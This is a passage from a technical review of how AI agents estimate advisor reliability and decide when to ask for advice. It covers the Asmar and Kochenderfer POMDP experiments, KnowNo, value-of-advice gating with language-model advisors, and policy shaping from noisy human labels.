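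The recovery is justified if the operator checked again before repeating the advice. If the operator misread the floor plan once and is now just insisting, the second "right" contains no new information, and the robot should keep its belief in right at 0.50 and its trust at 0.40. The update still counts the repetition as a new observation, as it did when the operator kept saying "west". A third "right" would raise the belief in right to 0.74 and trust to 0.64, so the robot would trust the operator more than it did at the start, only because the operator repeated a mistake. The robot could count only the first of several identical suggestions while the situation stays the same, but then it would also ignore an operator who had checked again.

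Observed results are a safer basis for trust. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) distinguishes between judging a source by how often its evidence matched the eventual outcome and judging it by one's own current beliefs. It describes the first as fairly unproblematic; the second is harder to do well. In the example, if the robot learned after the first suggestion that right was best, its trust would rise from 0.40 to 0.64. If left turned out to be best, trust would fall to 0.17. Partial evidence helps too. If a sensor that is correct 80% of the time pointed right, trust would rise to 0.55 without further advice. The joint update makes these adjustments automatically.

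Having to learn about the advisor also makes a confident agent slow to accept correction. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that it should go left, but it should go right. A reliable advisor looks afresh each time and keeps saying "right." If the robot knew that the advisor was 90% accurate, two suggestions would change its mind. If it starts out undecided about whether the advisor is reliable or random, it needs five, because the first two make it more suspicious of the advisor.

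### Results when the advisor stays the same

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method in Tag and RockSample with simulated advisors who followed the noisy-rational formula and made a suggestion at every step. To give the agents time to learn, they ran many trials in a row. When the robot left the RockSample grid, for instance, it went back to the start and faced a new set of good and bad rocks. The table shows average rewards per trial for a poor advisor (λ = 1) and a good one (λ = 5):

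| Agent | Tag, poor | Tag, good | RockSample(7,8), poor | RockSample(7,8), good | RockSample(8,4), poor | RockSample(8,4), good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Naive, follows all | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 | 3.2 | 16.3 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Assumes λ = 2 | −8.3 | −3.1 | 21.8 | 27.7 | 12.2 | 16.1 |
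| Assumes λ = 1 | −8.0 | −3.9 | 23.6 | 26.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| Infers λ | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

In RockSample(7,8) with the poor advisor, the naive follower scores 9.2 points lower than an agent that ignores the advice, while the inferring agent scores 2.0 points higher. The robot has 13 possible actions (four moves, sampling and eight checks). If the best action were worth one point more than each of the others, the poor advisor, with λ = 1, would suggest it only 18% of the time, compared with about 93% for an advisor with λ = 5. Even the poor advisor suggests an action slightly more often in states where it makes sense, and an agent that gives the advice little weight can use that information.

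Over a long run of trials, the agent that infers λ does about as well as one that was told the correct value. How much it gains by learning λ depends on what it would otherwise have assumed. With a poor advisor in RockSample(7,8), it scores 8.6 points more than an agent that always assumes λ = 5. Its advantage over an agent that always assumes λ = 2 is never more than 1.8 points in any of these tests, and is usually less than half a point. The tests also suit the method, because each advisor's true λ was on the agent's list and the advisor made mistakes in exactly the way the agent expected.

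### When the advisor's reliability changes

An advisor's reliability can change, as when an operator gets tired or a sensor gets dirty. An agent that assumes the advisor's type is fixed adapts slowly because it has accumulated too much evidence about how the advisor used to behave. Suppose the robot in the two-path example finds out after each suggestion whether it was correct, and 45 of the first 50 were. Its odds that the advisor is reliable are now about 100 million to one. If the advisor then becomes random, it would take twelve wrong suggestions in a row to bring the robot's trust below one half.

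Asmar and Kochenderfer address this with a switching probability, t. At each step, the advisor keeps its type with probability 1 − t and otherwise switches to one of the other types with equal probability. With five types and t = 5%, the chance of switching to any particular other type is 1.25%. In the two-path example, a 5% switching probability means that trust is never above 95% when a suggestion arrives, so two wrong suggestions in a row are enough to bring it below one half. The drawback is that a reliable advisor will sometimes make two mistakes in a row by chance and lose the agent's trust.

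In the Tag experiment on changing reliability, the advisor's λ changed at fixed points in a long series of trials. The agent that always assumed λ = 5 did very well while the true λ was 2 or more, but badly when λ fell to 1 or 0. The agent that assumed λ = 1 was steadier. Both agents that inferred λ coped with the whole range. After a drop in advice quality, the one that expected change (t = 5%) soon returned to nearly the best achievable score, while the one that expected no change kept losing reward for much longer. Expecting change did little harm when the advisor's reliability was constant. It lowered the score from 23.6 to 23.3 with the poor advisor in RockSample(7,8) and made no difference in Tag.

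A 5% switching probability causes more trouble when suggestions are rare, because the agent then forgets what it has learnt. If it is certain of the advisor's type and hears nothing for n steps, its belief in that type falls to

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9375^{\,n}$$

The 0.2 is an equal share among five types, and 0.9375 is 1 − (5/4) × 0.05. The agent is 62% sure of the type after ten steps and about 30% sure after 33. Asmar and Kochenderfer treat the knowledge as lost once less than a tenth of the total probability would have to move to make all five types equally likely, which happens at step 33. In one version of Tag, the agent could ask for only one suggestion per trial, and trials lasted about 32 steps, so it had forgotten nearly everything before it could ask again. Its average estimate of λ stayed close to 3.6, the mean of the five types, whatever the advisor's true λ was.

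Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest a lower switching probability as one solution, and it looks like a good tradeoff. At 1%, the agent's knowledge lasts about 166 steps instead of 33. In the two-path example, the agent would notice a change only one mistake later, losing trust in the advisor after three wrong suggestions in a row instead of two.

Some forgetting is useful, though, because it gives a discredited advisor another chance. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely hands cases to an expert cannot detect when the expert recovers, since it learns whether the expert was correct only on those cases. They suggest handing over a case now and then just to gather feedback.

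### Learning the pattern of change from records

Under the switching rule, a jump from λ = 5 to λ = 10 is at least as likely as a drop from 5 to 2, which is a poor model of a tired operator, whose reliability will probably fall. Asmar and Kochenderfer note that reliability often changes with something the agent could identify, such as a new operator, different hardware or a shift in the environment. They leave models that use this information to future work.

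If records of an advisor's past answers exist, the agent can learn from them how the advisor's reliability changes over time. Mou and colleagues trained an image classifier to decide when to hand a picture to a simulated expert whose accuracy rose and fell like a real annotator's. Their system includes a recurrent network, which carries information from one picture to the next and takes in whether the expert's last observed answer was correct. In simulations of three annotators, the system raised the combined accuracy of the classifier and expert by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a method that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

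Most of the gain came from knowing when the expert was likely to be at their best. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the system could already infer most of what it needed from the position in the sequence. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, adding up to 0.58 points in a sudden slump. If an operator's concentration fades at the same point in every shift, a robot might do nearly as well by tracking time into the shift as by using Bayesian inference about each suggestion. It would still need the inference when the operator departs from that pattern, for example because of illness.

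Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, also fit the dynamics to past data. Their system forecasts a quantity such as demand, and can use its own forecast or pay for an expert's. They assume that the world is in one of several hidden regimes, each with its own pattern of expert errors, and estimate the regimes and the chances of moving between them from an archive. On three real datasets, the system had lower costs than eight alternatives. But the archive has to contain every available expert's past forecasts and the actual outcomes, and a search team is unlikely to have such records for its operators. The method is also designed for forecasting, where the choice of expert doesn't change what happens next.

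### Advisors who are reliable only in some places

Reliability can also depend on where the agent is. Suppose an operator knows the ground floor of a building well and is correct there 95% of the time, but only guesses upstairs and is correct 50% of the time. A robot that spends equal time on both floors and keeps a single reliability estimate will settle at about 72%. On the ground floor, the robot will reject the operator's advice when it is 80% sure of its own choice, although it should follow the advice. Upstairs, it will follow worthless advice whenever it is only 60% sure. A switching probability doesn't solve this, because the robot would have to relearn the operator's reliability each time it changed floors.

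*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the single coefficient with one that varies between states. It uses states because they are often the best available sign that surroundings have become noisy or unfamiliar to a person. States can also indicate the person's goal, since people reach some states only on the way to particular goals. Whole sequences of actions could describe a person's weaknesses more fully, but the computations would usually be intractable.

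Adding this to the joint update would take a lot of computation. A separate λ for each floor of a two-storey building gives 25 combinations of types, and a separate λ for each of ten rooms gives almost ten million. Each suggestion would also be evidence about only one room. The agent therefore needs a way to apply what it learns in one place to similar places.

Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, do this for language models that answer questions with the help of other models. When a question arrives, the answering model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each advisor, the method learns how these numbers relate to whether the advisor's past answers were correct, so an advisor who did well on chemistry questions gets more weight on the next one that looks like chemistry. The estimated chance that an answer is correct is

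$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

Here μ is the predicted score (positive for a probably correct answer), v is the uncertainty about that prediction, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If μ is 0.5 and v is 0, p is 69%. With the same μ and v at 3, p is 60%. An advisor with no record starts at 50%.

Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of one answering model, Qwen3-14B, on the harder of two sets of tasks:

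| Share of misleading answers | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Advice without reliability estimates | 69.8 | 60.4 | 50.6 |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 71.6 | 68.6 |
| Share of questions on which BaRe-Mem used advice | 90% | 76% | 21% |

BaRe-Mem also estimates the answering model's own chance of being correct on each question, and ignores the advisors when their help seems unlikely to improve on it. When Feng and colleagues removed the option to ignore the advisors and kept only the weighting, accuracy on the harder tasks eventually fell below the no-advice baseline. Weighting only compares the advisors with one another, so it doesn't show whether even the best of them is better than no advisor.

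The method depends on someone checking a small share of the answers. Checking about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, produced a clear improvement. Even this much checking is hard for a robot, which seldom sees what the alternative action would have led to. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) presents a more direct method for learning when to request human help, which accounts for help being more useful in some states than in others.

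*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models can reason about this kind of variation when they are told the rules. In one of its 324 scenarios, an agent assigns jobs in several domains to a partner, and a software change partway through affects the partner's performance in only one domain. The agent has to work out which of its earlier observations still apply. Each scenario has three decisions, and Chu and Huang calculated the best choice for each. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice on all three in 96.9% of scenarios, while six other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

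Some of the weaker models revised their trust in the right direction but chose the wrong amount of protection. In a scenario about contracts, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. An agent therefore needs to weigh the drawbacks of acting on its estimate of reliability, even when that estimate is accurate.

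### When the agent's own values mislead it

Because λ is relative to the reward scale, an estimate from one task doesn't carry over to another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that nobody can identify λ from a person's choices without a reward function to calibrate it against. Those choices depend only on the product of λ and the action values, so a careful person with mild preferences looks the same as a careless person with strong ones. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent can estimate λ only because it knows the rewards of its task.

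The list of types has the same problem. Suppose the two options at each junction differ by 10 points and the advisor is correct 80% of the time, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.14. The nearest types on the list are 0, which means guessing, and 1, which in this task means making about one mistake in 22,000 suggestions. One known mistake is as strong evidence against λ = 1 as thirteen correct suggestions are for it. Since this advisor makes one mistake for every four correct suggestions, the agent will conclude that λ = 0 and ignore a useful advisor. The designer therefore has to choose types that suit the rewards of the task, and Asmar and Kochenderfer chose theirs by hand.

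The agent also judges every suggestion by its own action values, which may be wrong. Suppose the search robot's planner wrongly treats a narrow passage as slow and rates it 2 points below the main corridor. The operator knows that the robot fits through easily and recommends the passage. If the robot starts by assigning equal probability to all five types, then one such suggestion leads it to assign a 78% probability that the operator is choosing at random. After a second good suggestion at a similar junction, that probability rises to about 95%.

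The robot has then dismissed an advisor who could have corrected its planner, and the more often the operator is right about narrow passages, the less the robot trusts the operator. The main experiments could not reveal this problem, because the simulated advisors based their suggestions on the same computed policy as the agent. Better sensors would not help, because the robot's error is in its action values, not in its beliefs about where things are. Even a quick trip through the passage would not restore its trust, because the robot calculates those values before the search begins and the belief update never revises them.

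## Deciding when advice is worth asking for

In most of the experiments so far, suggestions arrived at every step and the agent only had to decide how to use them. A real operator may be watching six robots at once and answer only when one of them calls. Each call takes time, and an operator who gets too many may start to answer carelessly, so the agent also has to decide when to ask.

### What an answer is worth

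The value of asking is the reward the agent expects if it asks and acts on the answer, minus the reward it expects if it acts straight away, minus the cost of asking:

$$V_{\text{ask}} = \sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)\mid \sigma] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)] \;-\; c$$

Here σ is a possible answer, P(σ) is the probability of receiving it, c is the cost of asking, and 𝔼 is an average over the states the agent considers possible. The agent has to do this calculation before it hears the answer, so it must predict what the advisor might say and how it would itself act in each case.

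Suppose the search robot loses 10 points for a wrong turn. It is 70% sure that right is best, and its operator is correct 80% of the time. Without asking, the robot goes right and expects to lose 3 points. If it asks, the operator will say "right" with a probability of 62%, and the robot will go right as before. The operator will say "left" with a probability of 38%, which lowers the robot's confidence in right to 37%. The robot then switches to left, reducing its expected loss from 6.3 points to 3.7. A saving of 2.6 points with a probability of 38% is worth 1 point on average, so the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 1 point.

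| Robot's confidence | Operator's accuracy | Cost of a wrong turn | Value of an answer, before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 65% | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | 0.3 |

Asking is worth nothing here if no possible answer would change the robot's choice, even though any answer would change its beliefs. Uncertainty alone is not a good reason to ask. The robot in the last row has no idea which way to go, but the choice makes little difference.

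This calculation underestimates the value of asking because it covers only the decision at hand. An answer may also help at later junctions and show the robot how reliable the operator is.

### Advice budgets and robots that ask for help

Some early work limited the number of suggestions instead of putting a price on each one. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let a trained program advise a beginner a fixed number of times, with the teacher choosing the moments. In Pac-Man the teacher could make 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. They compared four ways of using the budget:

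- Early advising uses up all the suggestions at the start.
- Importance advising saves them for states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value.
- Mistake correcting also requires that the student is about to choose wrongly, so the student has to announce each move in advance.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess about the student's next move.

Importance advising depends on how much is at stake, and mistake correcting also depends on whether the advice would change anything. In Pac-Man, mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising. When the student and teacher both used the more sophisticated description of the game, early advising was no better than no advice. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The teacher there predicted the student's moves correctly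 only about half the time, so predictive advising lost its advantage over importance advising.

The comparison is a little unfair to early advising, which has no threshold to tune. The other three methods need an importance threshold, and Torrey and Taylor tried ten values for each teacher and reported the best one for each pair of teacher and student.

In all four methods, the teacher has to watch the student constantly. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the learner decide when to ask. The learner keeps five separate estimates of how good its situation or actions are, and asks for advice when they differ by more than a set amount. The estimates start out different and converge with experience, so the learner asks less as it improves. In a small grid with holes to avoid, it did as well as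 importance advising while using less advice, and it stopped asking before its budget ran out. It also earned the most reward in the video game Pong, although that result comes from 20 runs and the plot shows only 60% confidence intervals.

Disagreement between an agent's value estimates is an imperfect sign that advice would help. If one estimate gives left 9 points and right 5, and another gives them 3 and 1, the values differ widely but left scores higher in both. Disagreement also doesn't show whether the advisor knows any better than the agent. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses uncertainty to choose between asking the teacher, consulting a model built from the teacher's earlier advice, and acting alone, but notes that the value of information could be used instead. Uncertainty remains a common trigger for asking, for instance in *Uncertainty-Aware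 and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) present KnowNo, a system that lets the user choose an acceptable failure rate and has the robot ask for help often enough to stay within it. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score, and KnowNo discards those below a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, if a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which one the person means.

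The threshold comes from conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues label the correct option in 400 example scenarios and check how much confidence the model gave it. For an 85% success rate, the basic method sets the threshold so that the correct option clears it in 341 of the 400. If new scenarios resemble the examples, the correct option will then clear the threshold at least 85% of the time on average. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the last options on the list regardless of their content, and KnowNo still met the target by asking for help more often.

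A real robot arm using KnowNo to sort toy food, with a success target of 75%, completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at 58% of the steps. With a simpler method that had the same rate of correct plans, it asked at 72% of the steps, and when it never asked, it completed only 38% of the tasks. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, a robot using KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee assumes the robot can carry out whatever it chooses.

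KnowNo also assumes that the person always answers correctly. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of the trials. If the person had answered 10% of the questions wrongly, the rate of correct plans would have fallen by up to 7 points, to about 80%, which is below the target. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to teams in which robots can also ask each other for help, which makes the assumption of correct answers harder to defend. A single failure rate also counts all mistakes equally, whether the robot puts a can in the wrong bin or a metal bowl in the microwave.

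### Asking as an action

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer treat asking for advice as another action the agent can plan, much like using a sensor to check a rock in RockSample. The agent treats the suggestion it receives as an observation and updates its joint belief about the world and the advisor's type. In RockSample the world doesn't change while the robot asks, but in Tag the opponent keeps moving.

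Planning with this action involves a circular problem. To judge what an answer is worth, the agent has to know how likely each suggestion is, which depends on the action values. But the action values depend on what the agent can find out by asking. Asmar and Kochenderfer solve the task in two stages:

1. They solve it without the ask action, which gives a value for every other action in every state.
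2. They put these values into the noisy-rational formula to get the probability of each suggestion, then add the ask action and solve the larger task.

The advisor in this model never recommends asking, and it values actions as if the agent could not ask again. These assumptions let the planner look many steps ahead and count an answer's benefits at later steps, which the one-step formula leaves out.

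The table shows rewards in Tag when the agent could ask for advice without limit, with the number of requests per trial in brackets. The last two agents infer λ, and the last one also allows for a 5% chance that the advisor's type changes at each step.

| Agent | Random advisor (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.77 | −10.77 | −10.77 | −10.77 | −10.77 |
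| Assumes λ = 1 | −11.95 (2.3) | −10.77 (1.7) | −9.94 (1.5) | −9.16 (1.3) | −9.04 (1.2) |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −15.01 (21.6) | −11.74 (9.2) | −9.41 (5.7) | −7.34 (3.5) | −7.05 (3.2) |
| Infers λ | −11.28 (0.33) | −11.01 (5.3) | −9.13 (4.5) | −7.36 (3.2) | −7.06 (3.0) |
| Infers λ, expects change | −12.64 (5.8) | −11.09 (6.4) | −9.15 (4.5) | −7.41 (3.0) | −7.17 (2.8) |

Advice helps much less when the agent has to stand still to get it. When suggestions arrived at every step and the agent could keep moving, a λ = 1 advisor raised the score from −10.7 to −8.0. If it has to stop to ask, an agent that correctly assumes λ = 1 only matches the score of one that never asks. A λ = 5 advisor still helps, but raises the score only to −7.3, compared with −2.8 when the agent didn't have to stop.

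The agent that assumes λ = 5 asks for advice most often when its advisor is worst. With a random advisor, it makes 21.6 requests per trial, and the chase takes 85 steps instead of 35. Each useless answer leaves the opponent uncaught, so the agent asks again. With the best advisor, it makes 3.2 requests per trial.

Learning about the advisor removes most of this harm. The agent that infers λ makes 0.33 requests per trial to a random advisor, or about five over a run of 15 trials, mostly while it is still unsure about the advisor. It scores half a point below the no-advice baseline. Its chases average more than two steps longer, but asking accounts for only a third of a step, so most of the loss probably comes from acting on the random answers. With a λ = 1 advisor, it keeps asking and also scores slightly below the baseline.

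Expecting the advisor to change lowers the agent's score more than it did when asking carried no penalty. The last agent in the table keeps retesting the random advisor, asks 5.8 times per trial and scores 1.4 points less than the agent that assumes a fixed type. It keeps asking because it forgets old evidence, which also allows a discredited advisor to regain its trust.

### When the agent never asks

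In RockSample(8,4), each request cost 1 point, the same as a sensor check. The table again shows rewards, with requests in brackets:

| Agent | Random advisor (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Assumes λ = 2 | 4.9 (1.7) | 8.9 (1.3) | 10.4 (1.1) | 10.8 (1.0) | 10.9 (1.0) |
| Assumes λ = 5 | 3.2 (2.5) | 6.5 (2.7) | 9.5 (2.8) | 11.5 (2.7) | 11.8 (2.7) |
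| Infers λ | 10.2 (0) | 10.2 (0) | 10.2 (0) | 10.2 (0) | 10.2 (0) |

The agent that infers λ never asks for advice, so it scores the same as an agent without an advisor. This protects it from the random advisor, who would have reduced its score to 3.2 if it had assumed λ = 5. But it also misses the 11.8 it could have scored with the excellent advisor. Because it learns about advisors only from their suggestions, it cannot find out that this one is worth asking.

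Asmar and Kochenderfer call this behaviour rational, and it may be, given the agent's starting belief. Suppose the search robot is 70% sure of its choice, and its operator is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to guess. On average, the operator is right 70% of the time, so one answer is worth nothing to the robot. If the robot knew that the operator was 90% accurate, and a wrong turn lost it 10 points, an answer would be worth 2 points. But the robot will never learn how accurate the operator is if it asks its first question only when it expects the answer to improve its immediate choice.

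A few test questions can be worthwhile if the agent will work with the same advisor for long enough. For example, an agent that thinks its RockSample advisor is equally likely to be random or excellent (λ = 10) could use one trial to ask as if λ were 5. It would lose 7 points in that trial if the advisor is random, and gain 1.6 points in that trial and every later one if the advisor is excellent. If one trial were enough to tell the two apart, the expected gain would exceed the expected loss by the fifth trial. A planner that discounts later rewards may still reject the test. At a discount of 5% per step, a point earned 30 steps from now counts as only about 0.2 points.

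Asmar and Kochenderfer note that the agent would ask if its starting belief strongly favoured good advisors. A designer could therefore give the agent an optimistic starting belief, though this increases the damage a bad advisor can do before the agent learns that the advice is bad. The designer could also have the agent treat its first few requests as carrying no penalty, or require an occasional test question, much as Mou and colleagues suggest handing over a case now and then.

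### One request per trial, and an advisor who follows a rule

Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested a fixed limit on requests, because a penalty for each request doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask the operator only rarely. They add a counter of remaining requests to the state, and each request lowers it by one. The agent always sees the counter, so the hidden part of the state doesn't grow. The planner can then weigh using a request now against saving it for later. A robot with one request left should save it for the junction where an answer is worth most, even if an answer now would be worth slightly more than the penalty.

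With one request per trial in Tag, a good advisor improved the score only modestly. Asmar and Kochenderfer then changed the advisor's λ from 5 to 3, 1, 0 and then 10. While the advisor was good, the agents that inferred λ scored as well as the one that always assumed λ = 5, and they scored higher than it once the advice got worse. But during the bad periods they scored below an agent that never asked. With a single answer per trial, they had little evidence that the advisor had become unreliable. The agent that expected λ to change adapted sooner, although between requests it forgot most of what it had learned about the advisor.

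Another test used the rule-based advisor in Tag mentioned earlier, which breaks the noisy-rational assumption and speaks only when the opponent is close to the north, west or east wall and the agent is not. All the agents that asked for its advice beat the no-advice score of about −10.8:

| Agent | Reward | Requests per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes λ = 1 | −9.11 | 1.1 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −7.53 | 3.7 |
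| Infers λ | −7.46 | 3.8 |
| Infers λ, expects change | −7.35 | 3.1 |

The agent that expected change did slightly better than the others, and it made fewer requests than the other two that scored well. Perhaps it helps not to settle on one value of λ when none of them describes the advisor. The agents probably also missed information in the advisor's silence. When this advisor says nothing to an agent in the middle of the grid, the opponent is not near any of those three walls. But the noisy-rational formula only gives probabilities for suggested actions, so an agent can't use it to learn from silence.

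This result is encouraging, but the advisor is never wrong about which wall the opponent is near, so the test doesn't show what would happen with an advisor who makes systematic mistakes.

### Buying advice from a language model

The agents in Tag and RockSample know the rules of their task and can plan ahead. A reinforcement learner must learn by trial and error what its actions do, so it has only rough estimates of what an answer is worth. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studies such a learner that can buy advice from a language model. The main tests use two tasks from BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds with written instructions. The advisors are two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, both far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

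The learner uses one test to decide whether to buy an answer and another to decide whether to act on it. Before each possible call, it does the following:

1. It chooses the action it would take without advice.
2. It predicts how likely each answer is, including an unusable one, from the answers it has already paid for.
3. For each possible answer, it works out what it would actually do. If it would reject the suggestion, that answer adds nothing.
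4. It averages the expected results and subtracts what it expects without a call. This gives the predicted gain.
5. It subtracts a safety margin for errors in this estimate, and makes the call if the remainder is at least the price.

With a predicted gain of 0.010, a margin of 0.002 and a price of 0.005, for instance, it would buy the answer.

Once the answer arrives, the learner checks the suggested action a against its own estimates. For every action it has a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the value, and a passes only if

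$$L(s,a) \ge \max_{b} U(s,b) - \epsilon$$

The pessimistic estimate (lower bound) of the suggested action's value must be within ε of the highest optimistic estimate (upper bound) for any action. If ε is 0.5 and the highest upper bound is 5.5, the lower bound must be at least 5, so an action valued between 5.2 and 5.5 passes this test, but one valued between 4 and 5.4 fails. The learner must also rate the suggested action at least as highly as its own choice.

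Because the tests are separate, removing the penalty for calls would lead the learner to request many more answers, but each suggestion would still have to pass the second test. On a small artificial task where Shihab and colleagues knew the best actions, it also helped to judge the value of a call by the decision the learner would make after the answer, rather than by the suggestion itself. This cut the rate at which the learner accepted unsafe advice from 20% to 9% with the same number of calls.

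The table shows average returns over 20 runs with the 1.5B advisor. The numbers in brackets are total calls over 60 episodes. In GoToObj the learner has to reach a named object, and GoToLocal is a related task.

| Method | GoToObj | GoToLocal |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 (0) | 0.124 (0) |
| Always ask | 0.056 (3,408) | 0.054 (3,413) |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 (557) | 0.111 (585) |
| Predicted gain, no safety margin | 0.117 (139) | 0.107 (156) |
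| Predicted gain, calibrated margin | 0.122 (75) | 0.116 (59) |

On GoToObj, the full method beat never asking by 0.029 (margin of error 0.016) and made about 98% fewer calls than a learner that always asked. With the 7B advisor, the gain was 0.030 for 82 calls. Always asking was worse than never asking because the learner followed mediocre advice at nearly every step, even after its own policy had improved. Asking when uncertain didn't help either, because the learner was uncertain in almost every state. A stronger advisor might make constant asking more attractive, but it would still have to be better than the learner to justify the calls.

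The learner also made fewer calls as the penalty for calling rose. On GoToObj, it made 4.2 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.6 with a penalty of 0.01 and none with a penalty of 0.05.

### Where the method fell short

On GoToLocal, none of the methods for asking advice did better than never asking. The full method scored 0.116 and never asking scored 0.124, a difference within the margin of error, but the learner still asked for 59 answers. It had no way to tell that advice was useless for the task as a whole.

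In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, the check on the advisor's suggestions was too strict to help. They replaced half of the advisor's valid answers with plausible wrong ones. The check let through about 47% of the wrong answers and blocked about 35% of the correct ones. Even with this much bad advice, switching the check off raised the return by 0.022 on GoToObj and 0.026 on GoToLocal. No other value of ε they tried produced a reliable gain over having no check. A check based on the learner's own estimates will reject a lot of advice early in training, when those estimates are least precise and the learner most needs help.

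Shihab and colleagues prove that the learner will never buy an answer worth less than its price if its safety margin always covers the error in its estimate. The margin their proof supports was about 2.14, far more than any answer in these tasks could be worth, so a learner that used it never asked. The margin that worked in practice was about 0.002, but it had no such guarantee. Shihab and colleagues aimed for it to cover the error 90% of the time, but it did so in only 47% of the cases where the learner saw some benefit in asking. Using a separate margin for those cases raised this to 85% but made no clear difference to the return.

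The comparison most damaging to the full method tested when to ask for advice. Shihab and colleagues gave other learners the same number of calls as the full method, which predicts answers and estimates the value of decisions. With the 1.5B advisor on GoToObj, a learner that asked at random moments scored 0.097, one that made all its calls at the start scored 0.106, and the full method scored 0.116. The full method's lead over random timing was just large enough to be reliable, and it disappeared with the 7B advisor. Its lead over asking early, the simplest of Torrey and Taylor's methods, was within the margin of error in every test.

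This may be partly because the learner treats an answer only as a proposal and does not use it to revise its estimates. It accepts a suggestion only if the suggestion looks at least as good as its own choice, so advice can mainly replace random moves or settle near-ties. Random moves are most common at the start of training, so it is hard to do better than asking early. Choosing when to ask did work in the artificial task, where the exact value of an answer was available for calibration. The learner closed 47% of the gap to perfect advice with 0.12 calls per episode, compared with 7.8 calls for always asking.

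The method helps with deciding how many calls to make. Across five BabyAI tasks, the best fixed number of early calls with the 1.5B advisor ranged from 50 to 150. Without any tuning, the method's return was within the margin of error of the return from the best fixed number on each task. It didn't match that number of calls, though. On one task it made 224 calls, when the best fixed number was 75 early ones. On the tasks where advice barely helped, a small fixed budget would have been better once calls are counted against the return.

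In a longer run on GoToObj, the benefit of advice faded as the learner improved, and by episode 500 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. That run reduced random moves more slowly, so it doesn't show exactly how long the original gain would have lasted. Still, the fading benefit is another reason to ask most questions early. Early questions also show the agent what its advisor is like while there is still time to use that knowledge. The RockSample agent needed that knowledge but never used any questions to get it.

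## Learning from several trainers who make mistakes

The BabyAI learner in the previous section asked for suggestions before it acted. Many people find it easier to react to what a learner has just done, and a learner may have several such trainers. Suppose the search robot is practising in a mock building, with a dummy as the survivor. It still loses 1 point per move and earns 10 for finding the survivor, but it starts without knowing what its actions do. After some of its moves, instructors press a button for "right" or "wrong". These labels come immediately, while most of the reward comes at the end of a run. The rewards are always correct, but some of the labels are mistaken, and some instructors make more mistakes than others.

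The robot could convert each label into extra reward, perhaps +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and then learn as usual. But the size of the bonus is hard to choose. If it is too small, the labels have no effect, and if it is too large, the robot may repeat the same actions just to collect praise. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a method called Advise, which instead treats each label as evidence about whether the action was the best one available.

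### From labels to probabilities

Advise needs one number for the trainer, the accuracy C, which is the probability that a label is correct. For each action in each state, the learner subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get Δ. The probability that the action is good is then

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$
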